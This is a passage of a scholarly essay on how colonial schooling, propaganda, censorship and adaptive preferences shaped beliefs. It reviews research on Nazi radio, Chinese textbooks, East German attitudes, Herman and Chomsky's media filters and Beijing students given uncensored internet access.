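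In India, the early leaders of the Congress came largely from the class that Macaulay had wanted to create, and at first many of them argued as the British had taught them to. When Dadabhai Naoroji became the first Indian to win a seat in the House of Commons by popular election, in 1892, a fellow member wrote to him that Indians were "fit to govern ourselves, under the guidance of the Anglo-Saxon". *Responses to Empire* (Zachariah 2006) quotes the letter and describes how economic nationalists used the German economist Friedrich List's arguments for protecting new industries to attack British claims about the benefits of their rule. As the title of his book *Poverty and Un-British Rule in India* (1901) suggests, Naoroji held the British to their promises, much as the slaves Genovese describes held their masters to theirs. But because the British had promised eventual self-government, he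 could ask for more than better treatment. By the end of 1929 the Congress was demanding complete independence.

Some graduates of colonial schools did not want to break with the colonizer. Félix Houphouët-Boigny, who had trained at French colonial colleges in Senegal, sponsored the 1946 law that ended forced labour, and in 1958 he urged his fellow Ivorians to vote to stay in a community led by France. He still became the first president of an independent Ivory Coast. Kwame Nkrumah and Jomo Kenyatta, who both started at mission schools, became the first presidents of Ghana and Kenya.

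Macaulay had partly foreseen this. In a speech to the House of Commons in 1833, he said that educated Indians might one day demand European institutions, and that this would be the proudest day in English history. In his Minute, he predicted that all the "murmuring" against English education would come from people whom the government had paid to study Arabic and Sanskrit. Gandhi, Nehru and Jinnah, who led the movements that ended British rule in 1947, had all qualified as barristers in London.

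## Propaganda and schooling: how far they changed beliefs

Historians of colonial schools, like those of divine right and caste, can often only guess how many people believed what they were taught. Better records survive from the twentieth century, when governments had radio stations and compulsory schools, including election results and, from later in the century, opinion surveys. Economists and political scientists have used these records to compare people who received a message with similar people who did not. They have found that propaganda changed some minds, though usually fewer than the propagandists claimed, and that what people learned as children could stay with them into old age. In one case, schooling made pupils less willing to accept authority.

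### Measuring persuasion

The usual measure is the persuasion rate, the share of people reached by a message, and not already convinced, whom it moves. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced it in 2007 in a study of the American television channel Fox News. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, give this formula:

f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

Here f is the persuasion rate in per cent. T is the treated group, which the sender tried to reach, and C is the control group, similar people whom the sender left alone. The share of each group who behave as the sender wants is yT or yC, and the share who received the message is eT or eC. The term y0 is the share who would have behaved that way without a message. Researchers often can't observe y0, so they use yC instead.

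Suppose campaigners post letters urging people to vote, and turnout is 81 per cent in the streets they chose and 80 per cent elsewhere. The overall gain is only one point, but if 10 per cent of people in those streets got a letter and nobody elsewhere did, the gain among recipients is 0.01/0.1, or ten points. Of every hundred recipients, eighty would have voted anyway. The letters persuaded ten of the other twenty, so f is 50 per cent.

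At the same persuasion rate, propaganda adds less support when more people already agree with it. If everyone hears a broadcast with a persuasion rate of 10 per cent, it wins over a tenth of those who don't already support the party. That adds nine points to a party with 10 per cent of the voters but only four points to one with 60 per cent. A popular dictator may therefore gain little support from propaganda even if its persuasion rate hasn't fallen.

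Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, apply the idea to the British election of 1997, when several newspapers, including the *Sun*, switched their support to Labour. They estimate that 49.4 per cent of the papers' readers would have voted Labour anyway, 41.7 per cent did not vote Labour despite the switch, and 8.9 per cent voted Labour because of it. That last group is about 18 per cent of the readers who would not have voted Labour without the switch.

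This division assumes that nobody did the opposite of what the newspaper wanted. If some readers did, they cancel out part of the gain, and the calculation understates how many people the newspapers won over. The simpler formula can also overstate the effect, because it divides the change among people who received the message by the share of unconvinced people in the whole population, and the people who tune in to a station may differ from everyone else. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, an earlier paper by the same two economists, found that the usual measure often overstates the share of people a message persuades.

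With those cautions, the rates for political news in free countries are modest. DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculated about 12 per cent for Fox News, and 2 per cent for newspapers that endorsed Al Gore in 2000 when readers expected them to. An endorsement that surprised readers in Denver had a rate of 6.5 per cent. The highest rate for a news outlet, 19.5 per cent, comes from an experiment that gave people in Virginia free copies of *The Washington Post* and then asked about a thousand of them how they had voted. In every case, most people who were not already convinced stayed that way. DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that the rate varies with the message, the sender and what people believed before. They also don't count payment or threats as persuasion, and under a dictatorship those are hard to separate from the message.

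### Radio and rallies in Germany

German radio went from favouring the Weimar government to favouring the Nazis within a few years, which makes it unusually good for studying propaganda. Until 1929, stations mostly broadcast concerts, lectures and sport. When nationalists campaigned that year for a referendum to renounce the Treaty of Versailles, the government added political news that favoured its own side, and it gave the Nazis and the Communists no airtime. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the same stations began to broadcast Nazi propaganda.

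Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used the position and power of transmitters to calculate signal strength in each locality. They then compared changes in the Nazi vote between places that could and could not receive the broadcasts. The Nazis won 18.2 per cent of the vote in September 1930, and the researchers estimate that they would have won 22.3 per cent without radio. In March 1933 the Nazis won 43.9 per cent, compared with an estimated 41.0 per cent if radio had been switched off in January. The difference of 2.9 points is about a quarter of the party's gain since the November 1932 election.

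These estimates depend on the assumption that places with and without a signal would otherwise have voted alike. They show no effect of radio on outcomes from before its political broadcasts, which supports the assumption. The election of March 1933 was barely free, because the Nazis had arrested Communist leaders and attacked Social Democratic meetings. This terror could explain why the Nazis gained more where reception was good only if it was worse near the transmitters.

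Five weeks of radio broadcasts won the Nazis votes in the March 1933 election, even though the party was mainly courting poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. But the Nazis would have been by far the largest party without the broadcasts, and Hitler was already chancellor when they got control of radio. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, still claimed that August that they could not have taken power without it. He had every reason to praise his own department, and the historian Clemens Zimmermann thinks that such boasts misled later historians into believing that the propaganda had worked. New members also joined the party faster in places with radio after January 1933, but that is weaker evidence of belief, because joining the party in power could get someone a job.

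Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, found that Hitler's speeches between 1927 and 1933 had a negligible effect on the Nazi vote at five national elections. Hitler tended to speak where the party had most to gain, so simply comparing the towns he visited with the rest would credit him with votes that the Nazis would have won anyway. Selb and Munzert therefore compared changes in the vote and adjusted for where he chose to speak.

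Selb and Munzert found one exception, the presidential run-off of April 1932. The campaign was very short, and Hitler's opponent, the 84-year-old Paul von Hindenburg, made no public appearances. They estimated that Hitler gained one to two percentage points in the areas where he held rallies, according to IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't the Deciding Factor in Nazi Party Rise*.

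In a Hertie School press release, the two men advise scepticism towards the idea that charismatic leaders play a key role in the rise of right-wing populist movements. Their method can't settle that, because if newspaper reports of a speech in Munich impressed readers in Hamburg as much as the audience in the hall, votes would have risen in both cities and the comparison would show no effect. They have shown that a visit from Hitler added little to whatever else was drawing people to his party.

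### Broadcasts against the Jews

After the summer of 1933 the Nazi Party was the only one left, so votes no longer measured what people thought. Adena and colleagues instead measured what ordinary Germans did to Jews. They counted the open letters that readers sent to the anti-Semitic newspaper *Der Stürmer* between 1935 and 1938, and the Jews whom the regime deported to concentration camps before 1942, mostly after someone had denounced them. Both numbers were higher where people could hear the broadcasts.

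That average combines opposite effects in different places. The broadcasts had the strongest effect where people had murdered Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50, or had voted for extreme nationalists in 1924. In places with a sizeable Jewish community and no such history, better reception led to fewer letters and fewer deportations. Listeners there may have concluded from the broadcasts that the regime was worse than they had thought. The usual calculations of persuasion rule out this kind of backlash.

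Adena and colleagues also use the split to ask whether the radio changed opinions or told people that nobody would punish them. Permission gives no one a reason to do less, so it can't explain the drop in tolerant places, and they conclude that at least part of the effect came from persuasion. That seems right for the tolerant places. In the hostile ones, permission may still explain much of the effect, and the radio may have changed what people did without changing what they believed. A man who had always hated his Jewish neighbour needed only some assurance that it was safe to write to *Der Stürmer* and that others were doing the same.

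### Children as pupils of the regime

Later surveys of people who were children under the Nazis give better evidence about belief, because nobody gained by repeating the regime's slogans once it had gone. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, in *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (2015), used surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked Germans a series of questions about Jews. They classed people as committed anti-Semites if they gave extreme answers to a wide range of these questions. The share of committed anti-Semites was two to three times as high among Germans who had grown up under the Nazis as in the population as a whole. The average opinion of Jews was also worse among people born in the 1920s and 1930s than among those born earlier or later.

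These people had left school more than fifty years before and had since lived through the Nuremberg trials and decades of official condemnation of Nazism. Older Germans, who had heard the same broadcasts as adults, held milder views, so old age is unlikely to explain the younger group's views, and so is the radio alone. The effect was largest among people from districts that had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914, much as Adena and colleagues found for the broadcasts.

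Voigtländer and Voth can't separate the effects of lessons, the Hitler Youth and parents who held the same views. Younger Germans may also be more careful about what they tell an interviewer, which would exaggerate the gap between them and the Nazi generation, though it would not explain why the oldest people gave milder answers. Even among those who had grown up under Hitler, only a small minority held, or at least admitted to, committed anti-Semitic views in old age.

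China provides a cleaner test of the effect of lessons alone. Between 2004 and 2010 the government introduced new senior secondary textbooks, partly to shape pupils' political views, and provinces adopted them in different years. For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Davide Cantoni and four colleagues surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University who had entered senior secondary school between 2006 and 2009. Students from Beijing who started in 2006 used the old books, and those who started in 2007 used the new ones. Schools in Gansu province kept the old books until 2010, so students from Gansu show how opinions would have changed between those two years without the new books. Subtracting the change in Gansu from the change in Beijing gives the effect of the books, as long as nothing else changed opinions in Beijing alone.

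The government had put in writing what it wanted the books to achieve, so Cantoni and his colleagues could compare the results with those aims. The books often had the intended effect. Students who had used them trusted officials more, viewed how China is governed more favourably, were more inclined to see the country as democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. It was less clear whether they also behaved differently.

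Students at the country's most selective university are good at learning the answers expected of them, and the textbooks had helped prepare them for the entrance examination. Some may therefore have given the researchers the examination answer. Clever students with access to other sources may also be the hardest to influence, in which case ordinary pupils would have changed more. Jun and Lee add that the standard statistical method of the time can give biased results when a reform reaches different places in different years, so the exact size of the effects is uncertain.

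Even so, the comparison isolates the effect of the lessons' content unusually well, because students with the old and new textbooks had spent the same number of years in class, under the same party and with the same censors controlling what else they could easily read.

### How long the effects last

Germany's division after 1945 and reunification in 1990 let researchers study what happens to beliefs when the system behind them disappears. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln, in *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked whether the state or private individuals should provide for the unemployed, the sick and the old. East Germans favoured the state much more than West Germans did, even after the economists allowed for differences in income and other reasons for wanting state support. The gap was widest for older East Germans, who had lived longest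 under Communism.

The gap between East and West Germans' views on the role of the state was closing, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would disappear in one to two generations, or about twenty to forty years. They attributed about two-thirds of the narrowing to people changing their minds, and the rest to older people dying and younger ones growing up.

East and West Germany may have differed before Communist rule. In *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (2020), Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann showed that the future East already had a larger working class and fewer churchgoers before the Second World War. About a fifth of its population left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left were probably the least friendly to socialism. Part of the gap between East and West therefore reflects who lived there, and the regime's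 effect was smaller than the full gap.

East Germans had relied on the state for jobs, housing and pensions for decades, and many lost their work after reunification. Those who still think the state should support the unemployed may have learned this in a classroom, but they may equally have compared the two systems and preferred that part of the old one. As in the example of the villager and his lord, this is a view about the bargain, and it is little evidence of whether they ever accepted that the Communist Party had a right to rule. Most East Germans could also watch West German television, so they had held these views while having access to the other side's news.

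The hatred of Jews that Voigtländer and Voth measured seems to have lasted longer than the East Germans' faith in the state, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used very different questions. One possible reason is that daily life tests only some beliefs. East Germans found out after 1990 how private insurance and unemployment worked. A German with a low opinion of Jews in the 1960s might never have met one, because so few had survived in the country.

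### Schooling that weakened authority

An experiment in western Kenya suggests that schooling can also make people less obedient to their rulers. In 2001 and 2002, a charity offered scholarships to girls in randomly chosen primary schools if they scored among the top 15 per cent in the district's examinations. Girls at those schools got better marks, and more of them went on to secondary school. Willa Friedman, Michael Kremer, Edward Miguel and Rebecca Thornton questioned them several years later, as young women, for *Education as Liberation?* (2016).

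Women from the schools chosen by lottery were less likely than women from the other schools to accept that a husband may beat his wife. They were also less willing to defer to political authority and knew more about politics. Because the schools were chosen by lottery, these differences can't be due to brighter or more rebellious families, as they might be for the first pupils in Benin. But the contest itself may have taught the girls, for example, that they could compete and win, and nobody can separate that from the effect of the extra schooling.

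The women did not feel more able to influence politics, did not take a larger part in community life and were no more likely to say they would vote, but they were more inclined to think that political violence could be legitimate. They had stopped believing in the authorities without finding much they could do about them. Gaventa's miners might have described themselves in roughly the same way.

Friedman and her colleagues suggest that earlier researchers may have confused cause and effect when they concluded that schooling teaches people to accept authority. Children who already respect their elders may stay at school longer.

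The Kenyan and Chinese findings are compatible. China changed what pupils were taught but not how many years they spent at school, while in Kenya some girls got more of the same lessons and better marks. Textbooks can push pupils towards the government's view, even as literacy, arithmetic and a wider circle of acquaintances make them harder to rule. A government that expands its schools gets both effects and can't be sure which will be larger.

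### When propaganda works

People's existing beliefs seem to matter most. Anti-Semitic broadcasts were well received in towns with a history of anti-Semitism, and Nazi schooling had the most effect in districts that had voted for anti-Semites before the First World War. But the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2019) that everyone who receives persuasive information shifts in the same direction by about the same amount, whatever they believed before. His evidence comes largely from experiments in which people read an argument about a policy and then give their opinion.

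Coppock is probably right that ordinary political arguments rarely turn people against the view being argued for. But people who hear a broadcast urging them to hate their neighbours also learn something about the government behind it, and this can turn them against the message. Adena and colleagues also relied on denunciations and letters, which are actions and not opinions. If hatred of Jews rose slightly in every town, only the towns where it was already high might have had many people ready to act on it.

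A monopoly on propaganda also helps, though less than one might expect. Hitler's speeches made a difference only in the election in which his opponent did not go out campaigning, and radio held back the Nazi vote as long as the party was kept off the air. In Russia in 1999, a single independent television station raised the vote for parties opposed to Putin, with a persuasion rate that DellaVigna and Gentzkow put at nearly 8 per cent, which gives a government good reason to want such stations off the air. But when the Nazis gained control of the radio, the first five weeks added only about three percentage points to their vote.

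The evidence that propaganda works better on the young comes mainly from Germans who were children under Hitler. An eight-year-old has few settled political opinions for a new message to contradict and cannot walk out of the lesson, so the effect of youth may largely reflect weak prior beliefs and the state's monopoly on the message. The East German evidence complicates this a little, because the oldest people were the most attached to the state. Those born around 1930 had spent their working lives under Communism as well as part of their youth, and nobody can tell which counted for more.

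Propagandists trust repetition more than any other condition, but these studies test it least. In a 1977 laboratory experiment, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino read people the same plausible statements several times over a month, and the listeners grew more confident that the statements were true, even the false ones. Advertisers, who have the money to run experiments, have found less effect from repetition. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe tests in the 1960s in which the brewer Anheuser-Busch raised its advertising in some markets and cut it in others. Sales rose in both, and the company cut its advertising in most markets.

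Beer drinkers already knew the product, so repeated advertisements gave them no new information. Ten years of school lessons are different because each lesson builds on the last and examinations reward pupils for remembering them. Propaganda may also work on people who do not believe it, by showing that the government is strong enough to put its slogans everywhere, but a persuasion rate can't measure that effect.

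## Censorship, distraction and manufactured consent

Radio stations and textbooks changed opinions by what they told people, but governments and newspaper owners can also change opinions by leaving things out. A newspaper that reports the three battles an army won and omits the four it lost has printed nothing false, but a reader who believes it will think the army is winning, without having to accept any doctrine. He could allow for the missing reports, but people are bad at this. The economist Benjamin Enke found in experiments that people judge by the evidence in front of them and neglect what they have not seen.

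### The manufacture of consent

The American journalist Walter Lippmann wrote leaflets for the US Army to drop on German troops in 1918. In *Public Opinion* (1922), he argued that people act on the pictures of the world in their heads, because they can see very little of it themselves. He described an island where English, French and German residents depended on a mail boat for their news. In September 1914 the boat brought word that their countries had been at war for more than six weeks. The residents had gone on behaving as friends during that time.

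Lippmann concluded that whoever stands between an event and the public can shape opinion about it. He reported that at the worst moment of the battle of Verdun, General Joffre and his staff argued over the nouns and adjectives in the next day's press announcement. Lippmann called this work the "manufacture of consent" and thought that psychology and modern communications had greatly improved an old art. Because he doubted that voters could ever know enough to direct a government, he wanted independent experts to supply officials with reliable facts. The philosopher John Dewey replied that experts cut off from the public would become a class with interests of their own.

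Edward Bernays, who had worked for the American government's wartime propaganda office, turned manufacturing consent into a business. In *Propaganda* (1928), he called the deliberate manipulation of people's habits and opinions "an important element in democratic society". He preferred arranging news to making arguments. By his own account, he sold bacon for a meat packer by getting a doctor to ask thousands of colleagues whether a hearty breakfast was healthier than a light one, then sending their answer to the newspapers.

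In the early 1950s Bernays worked for the United Fruit Company while Guatemala's elected government was taking the company's land to give to peasants. He took American journalists on tours of Guatemala and supplied them with stories about communism there. The CIA helped to overthrow the government in 1954, but it had its own Cold War reasons, so nobody can say how much his campaign mattered. His claims of success deserve the same suspicion as Goebbels's, because he was selling his services.

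### Herman and Chomsky's five filters

Edward Herman, an economist, and Noam Chomsky, a linguist, took Lippmann's phrase for the title of *Manufacturing Consent* (1988). They argued that the American press served the interests of government and big business without anyone having to direct it. In their account, news passes through five filters before it reaches the public:

- **Ownership.** Starting a newspaper or a television network costs so much that only rich people and large companies can do it, and they have investments and government contacts to protect.
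- **Advertising.** A paper with poor readers struggles even if it has many of them. Britain's *Daily Herald*, a Labour paper, had almost twice as many readers as *The Times*, the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian* combined, but advertisers did not want them, and it closed in 1964.
- **Sources.** Reporters need a steady supply of usable stories, which the White House, the Pentagon and corporate press offices provide cheaply. A reporter who offends them may lose access.
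- **Flak.** Organised complaints, lawsuits and threats to withdraw advertising make some stories expensive to print.
- **Anticommunism.** Politicians could discredit critics by calling them soft on communism, and journalists accepted charges against communist states on weaker evidence. Herman and Chomsky later suggested that faith in the market had taken over part of this role.

They tested the idea by comparing news coverage of similar events that differed in how useful they were to the American government. In October 1984, Polish secret policemen murdered Jerzy Popiełuszko, a priest who supported the Solidarity trade union. Herman and Chomsky compared coverage of his death with coverage of the murders of a hundred religious people in Latin America, mostly in countries with American-backed governments. The hundred included Óscar Romero, the archbishop of San Salvador, whom a gunman shot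 while he was saying Mass in 1980, and four American churchwomen whom Salvadoran guardsmen killed later that year. *The New York Times* ran 78 articles on Popiełuszko, ten of them on the front page, and three editorials. It ran 57 articles on the hundred others combined, eight of them on the front page, and no editorials.

Factors other than the filters can explain part of this gap. Poland put the killers on trial within months, which gave reporters something new to write about every day, and such a murder was rarer in Poland than in El Salvador. But the shooting of an archbishop at the altar was also unusual, and the government's failure to try anyone for it could have been a story in itself. The comparison is good evidence that the paper gave more attention to an enemy's crimes, but it can't show which filter was responsible, or whether the editors were following their readers' interest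 in the Cold War.

Critics have often called the theory a conspiracy theory. Herman and Chomsky reply that it requires no plot, because editors hire people who already share their assumptions and everyone learns which stories cause trouble. The harder objection is that American journalists exposed Watergate and reported critically on the Vietnam War. The media scholar Daniel Hallin found, in *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), that coverage of Vietnam became more critical as officials began to disagree with one another. Herman and Chomsky take such findings as support for their view that the press reports quarrels among the powerful. They count Watergate as one of these quarrels, since the burglars had broken into the offices of a major party. They point out that newspapers paid little attention when it emerged that the FBI had spent years burgling and disrupting the small Socialist Workers Party.

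The Watergate example is a good one, but the reply has the same weakness as Gramsci's concept of hegemony. If obedient coverage confirms the theory and critical coverage shows only that the powerful were divided, no coverage could count against it. The paired comparisons are a better test because the theory predicts which story should get less space.

The book also offers little evidence that the public consented. In surveys that the Chicago Council on Foreign Relations commissioned in 1978 and 1982, about 70 per cent of Americans called the Vietnam War fundamentally wrong and immoral, although the major papers had mostly treated it as a well-meant mistake. Herman later replied that he and Chomsky had described how the media behave and had never claimed that media propaganda always works.

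### Fear, friction and flooding

American editors left material out under commercial and political pressure, but anyone could still publish it in a small magazine. A dictatorship can punish people for publishing such material, but the political scientist Margaret Roberts argues in *Censored* (2018) that the Chinese government relies on punishment less than outsiders assume. She distinguishes three methods of censorship, which she calls fear, friction and flooding.

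Censorship through fear deters people from spreading or seeking information by threatening them with punishment. It works only if they know what the government forbids, and knowing this can make them curious. The Chinese government therefore aims it mainly at journalists, activists and well-known bloggers. In September 2014 it suddenly blocked Instagram, which many people used every day for harmless purposes. Roberts and William Hobbs found that the block led many of them to get software for evading the censors, which they then used to visit other blocked sites for the first time.

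Friction makes information slow, expensive or awkward to reach. When a page loads badly, the cause may just be a bad connection, so people give up without noticing that they have been blocked. China's Great Firewall, a network of blocks, mostly works this way. Software that gets around it cost between nothing and 25 dollars a month in 2015, but only about 3 per cent of Chinese internet users regularly bought it.

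Flooding buries unwelcome information under other material. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Roberts studied leaked emails from the propaganda office of one district in Jiangxi province and estimated in 2017 that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year. The people writing these posts changed the subject by praising the country and its heroes, often when protest seemed likely, and rarely argued with critics. The national total is a rough extrapolation from one district, but the emails are direct evidence of what the writers were doing.

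### Free access for students in Beijing

If friction and flooding work because people don't care enough to look, removing the barrier should change little. The economists Chen and Yang tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018) with about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities. They set aside 331 who already used software to get around the censors, and in December 2015 gave a random two-thirds of the rest free access to a fast service of this kind for 18 months.

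Only 55 per cent of the students who were given just access to the evasion software activated it, while 86 per cent of students who won a subscription to a video-streaming site activated theirs within a week. Fewer than 5 per cent of those who actively used the evasion software read foreign news regularly. The active users spent their time on sites such as Google, YouTube and Facebook, where encryption prevented the researchers from seeing what they viewed.

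Other students also received encouragement for four months. Newsletters that told them about blocked news sites had almost no effect. Then the researchers offered 2.50 dollars for each correct answer on four quizzes, whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. Those who had activated the software spent 5.6 minutes a week on that site. They continued to read it after the payments stopped, especially in weeks with news that domestic media had suppressed. At the end, about 23 per cent of the encouraged students paid to renew the service.

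Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated the value of foreign news rather than feared reading it. The small payments support this, since few people would risk serious punishment for $2.50. Chen and Yang also point out that most students used the software to visit pornographic sites, though they knew it logged their activity. This is weaker evidence, because students may reasonably think the authorities care less about pornography than about politics.

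Students who had received both access and encouragement changed their minds on many subjects. On average, they correctly answered 0.9 more of seven questions about recent censored events than other students did. They guessed that China's economy would grow by 5.9 per cent in 2017, about 0.9 percentage points below the other students' guess, and their trust in the central government was about 1.6 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. Chen and Yang estimate a median persuasion rate of about 45 per cent, far above the rates for news in free countries, perhaps because these students had heard so little of the other side. Not all of the students' new beliefs were correct, since they also forecast a fall in the Shanghai stock market, which rose.

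The students' trust fell when they learned more, so it was at least partly sincere belief, and censorship had been protecting it. Chen and Yang wrote in a January 2018 draft that the students were more willing to act for change, but by September the researchers reported no change in self-reported direct engagement, such as joining protests. The share of students planning to apply to graduate schools abroad did rise, by 13.5 points from 21 per cent.

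About a quarter of the students dropped out before the final survey, at similar rates in every group. Most came from one elite university, so other people might react more or less strongly. News spread slowly among the students. If one read about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know of it. The two economists calculated that giving free access to many more students would leave the censors' control intact, while encouraging all of them to read would inform the whole student body. Yang told the American Economic Association that opponents of censorship have to think about demand for information as well as supply.

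### West German television in the East

Through West German television, most East Germans had the kind of access that Chen and Yang provided, and their government had largely stopped trying to prevent it. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, found that West German television increased support for Communist rule among young people, although many Western scholars and politicians had credited it with undermining the regime. They used an anonymous survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, that an East German institute carried out between November 1988 and February 1989.

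Viewers and non-viewers of West German television supported the regime about equally, but this comparison is misleading because people who already disliked the regime may have been keener to watch. Kern and Hainmueller therefore used geography. Western signals hardly reached the district around Dresden, where 64 per cent of respondents never watched West German television, compared with 2 per cent elsewhere. In its simplest form, their method divides the gap in regime support between Dresden and the other districts by the gap in viewing. This estimates the effect on people who watched only because they could receive the signal. Among them, watching raised average agreement with three pro-regime statements by 11 to 15 per cent.

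Their explanation is escapism. East Germans watched mainly for entertainment, and an evening of it made life under Communism more bearable. Young people who could watch were also considerably more satisfied with their leisure. Applications to emigrate fit this explanation. In the Dresden district, counties with no reception had about 6 applications per thousand residents a year between 1985 and 1988, while counties with full or partial reception had fewer than 3. In the town of Weissenberg, where residents had illegally put up a satellite dish, the mayor and local party officials begged the state not to remove it, saying that people were "much more content" and had withdrawn their applications. The officials had reason to exaggerate because they wanted to keep the dish, but the party leadership largely freed the private use of dishes in August 1988.

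People in Dresden knew that other East Germans could watch West German programmes, and another possible explanation for the result is that they were angry with the government for leaving them out. In that case, missing television lowered support in Dresden, but watching it did not raise support elsewhere. Hardly anyone can have learned Marxism from West German television, yet respondents who could watch it were also more likely to say they were convinced of Marxism. Their answers probably expressed satisfaction with daily life more than belief in a doctrine. Their lives were slightly better than those of people in Dresden, which probably made them readier to accept the regime, like the villager who puts up with his lord because the payment is bearable.

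It did not save the government, which lost control of the Berlin Wall within a year of the survey. West German television does not seem to have played an important part in mobilising the 1989 protests either. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern later looked for evidence that it had and found none.

### Dictators who hide their violence

The East German regime tolerated foreign television but still had the Wall and a huge secret police. In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue that many recent dictators have replaced mass violence with control of information. They cite Putin's Russia before the war in Ukraine, Hugo Chávez's Venezuela and Alberto Fujimori's Peru, and regard Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore as a pioneer. Such rulers hold elections, allow some opposition and claim to be competent managers. An educated minority sees through this, so the ruler quietly buys off or censors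 its members. Everyone else concludes, reasonably but wrongly, that the country is in good hands. Open brutality would undermine that belief. Lee recalled that after the killings around Tiananmen Square, he told China's premier how he had once ended a student sit-in by cutting off the water and electricity and waiting.

To measure the change, the two men collected data up to 2015 on leaders who took power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years.

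| Per cent of dictators with | Earlier group | Took office in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 political killings a year | 62 (1980s) | 28 |
| More than 1,000 political prisoners in the worst year | 59 (1970s) | 16 |
| More than 100 political prisoners in the worst year | 88 (1970s) | 44 |
| Allegations of torturing dissidents | 96 (1980s) | 74 |

Human rights groups now report abuses more thoroughly than they used to, so violence may have fallen more than the figures show. The fall in killings is also steeper outside countries with civil wars. But 28 per cent of dictators is still a large share, and Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria killed nearly 1,500 people a year by their estimate, excluding deaths in combat.

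These figures show less about what people believed. Raúl Castro's government killed far fewer opponents than Fidel's, but by the time he took over, opponents were often in exile or already knew what resistance cost, and a ruler has little need to kill people who are afraid. Guriev and Treisman have better evidence from the Gallup World Poll. In democracies, highly educated people tend to approve of their government more than others do, while in authoritarian states they tend to be more critical and more aware of censorship. This fits the idea that less educated people were misinformed, though they may also be more cautious with an interviewer.

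Some of these rulers have since returned to open repression. Guriev and Treisman already conceded that Turkey might have done so after the attempted coup of 2016, when the government detained tens of thousands of people. Russia does more damage to their argument, because Putin was one of their main examples. According to *The Putin Myth*, the assault on the liberal opposition accelerated with the jailing of Alexei Navalny in January 2021, and almost all independent media closed or went into exile after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Meduza's *Putin’s ‘fear dictatorship’* (2023) notes that Guriev and Treisman had warned, in a book they finished before the invasion, that Putin was relying more on force. Guriev told Project Syndicate that Putin had since abandoned the newer model completely.

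A ruler who can switch back this quickly never gave up his police, so Russians may have had reason to be afraid even when the government was killing few of them. A column on VoxEU argues that the distinction still holds because rulers of the newer kind torture and kill far fewer people than the old despots did, and warns that other rulers will return to violence if Putin wins in Ukraine. Guriev and Treisman's figures stop seven years before the invasion, so they can't show whether others already have.

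## Adaptive preferences and internalized oppression

The Beijing students who ignored foreign news did not miss what they had never had, and their lack of interest helped the censors. In the same way, people may stop wanting all kinds of things they can't get, such as fair pay, schooling or a say in government, and their rulers then have no demands to refuse.

In philosophy, an adaptive preference is a wish that has shrunk or shifted to fit a person's poor options. Internalized oppression occurs when members of a subordinate group hold the low view of themselves that is used to justify their subordination. A woman who has given up hoping for a man's wage may have an adaptive preference. If she also thinks women's work is worth less, she has internalized her oppression.

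### The fox and the grapes

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes that he can't reach and declares that they are too green. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, used the story to raise a problem for utilitarians, who think that a society should satisfy people's wants as far as possible. The fox no longer wants the grapes, so by that standard he loses nothing if he never gets them. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason for keeping them from him. If it were a good reason, a ruler could do right by his subjects simply by making most things unattainable, so that people stopped wanting them.

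Elster contrasted the fox with people who deliberately train their wishes to fit what they can have, which he called character planning. A runner with a ruined knee, for example, might take up swimming and work at enjoying it. The fox's preferences change without his awareness. This kind of change usually lowers a person's opinion of what is out of reach, and it often goes further than necessary.

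Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, accepts the contrast but thinks Elster never identified what separates the two. Forming unconsciously doesn't make a preference suspect, since hunger and tiredness also form that way. A preference can be suspect even if the person approves of the change. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman imagined a wife who has learned to want to be obedient and so suppresses her reluctance to wash the dishes. She approves of her obedience, but her reluctance seems more truly her own. Colburn proposes that the trouble is covert influence, which works only if the person is unaware of it. The fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he admits that he thinks so only because they hang too high, whereas the swimmer can know how his knee led him to enjoy swimming and still enjoy it.

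Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argued instead that only the character planner ends up with preferences that fit together. The fox who rejects the grapes he can't reach presumably still likes ripe fruit, so his preferences conflict. Colburn's version is more useful for studying domination because it suggests that researchers could tell people how they came to want so little and see whether they still want so little afterwards.

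### What did Jayamma want?

As *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) recounts, the economist Amartya Sen found an example of people who ask for little in a survey from 1944, just after the Bengal famine. Widows were worse nourished than widowers and had more of the illnesses that follow from hunger, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows called their health ill or indifferent, compared with 48.5 per cent of the widowers. A government that went by people's own reports would have treated the men first. Sen concluded that a society should look at what people are able to do and be, such as being well fed, and not only at how satisfied they are.

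But the survey asked about health, not about what the widows wanted. A widow may have compared herself with other widows, or thought it wasn't her place to complain to an official. The figures are good evidence that contented answers can hide a bad condition, but they can't show whether the widows would have refused a better meal.

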